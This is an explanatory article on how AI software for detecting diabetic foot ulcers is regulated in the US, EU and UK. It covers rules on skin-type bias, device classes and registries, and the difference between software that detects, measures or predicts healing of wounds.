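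Even the stricter rules would not settle the question for foot ulcers, because they don't specify how many patients of each skin type a study needs or how large a gap in accuracy is acceptable. The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters is more specific and sets a minimum share of participants with very dark skin. Its draft guidance on AI devices in general, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example of a model card, a short standard description of a system. According to *Medical Device Developments' FDA issues draft guidance for AI based device development*, this draft also recommends ways to reduce bias, but its recommendations are not binding.

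Neither order clearly covers the use patients need most, which is finding ulcers at home. The wound class is for healthcare providers assessing a wound, not for patients looking for one. In the March order, the FDA says using lesion software for general screening or triage is outside the scope of the decision and would need more data. A home detector for foot ulcers would probably face the same objection, because its users would be untrained and nobody would have found a suspicious spot first.

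### Rules in the EU and UK

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The software belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, as a missed foot ulcer can.

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds data rules for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need independent assessment. Developers must use data that sufficiently represent the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must check the data for bias. A detector trained almost entirely on light-skinned patients in one English county would be hard to defend under those rules if its maker sold it across Europe. However, neither law sets a minimum number of patients with dark skin.

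Great Britain regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate software of this kind. An independent review published by the UK government in 2024 examined bias in pulse oximeters and AI devices, but its recommendations are not legally binding.

### Checking what a product is authorised to do

The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices has about 1,450 entries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

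Searching the list for "foot ulcer" may miss products. The FDA compiles the list partly by looking for certain terms in authorisation documents and warns that it may be incomplete, according to *FDA Law Blog's FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. A buyer should also look up the product code. The FDA entry for wound assessment software, code SHY, describes a system that analyses multispectral images, which record more bands of light than an ordinary photograph, to find burn tissue that won't heal. The EU's Eudamed database and the UK regulator's register also list devices, but an entry in either is not evidence of how well a product finds ulcers.

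The authorised use matters more than the product's name, because "wound AI" can refer to software with quite different jobs.

| Job | What the software reports | What a study should compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a foot has an ulcer, and where | An examination of the whole foot by someone who has not seen the result |
| Measurement | The size of a known wound | Repeated measurements by trained staff, including changes between visits |
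| Healing prediction | The chance that a known wound will heal by a set date | What had happened to the patient by that date |

DeepView calculates the area of a burn and predicts which parts will not heal, so its authorisation does not show whether AI can find an unnoticed ulcer in a phone photograph. Wound Viewer, a device in the review by Zulfiqar and colleagues, measures and classifies wounds that a clinician has already found.

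Several systems for measuring foot ulcers are on sale, but most have no published assessment of their accuracy, partly because the ulcers often lie on curved surfaces, according to the same review. A clinic could reasonably buy one to track known wounds, provided staff don't rely on it to detect new ones.
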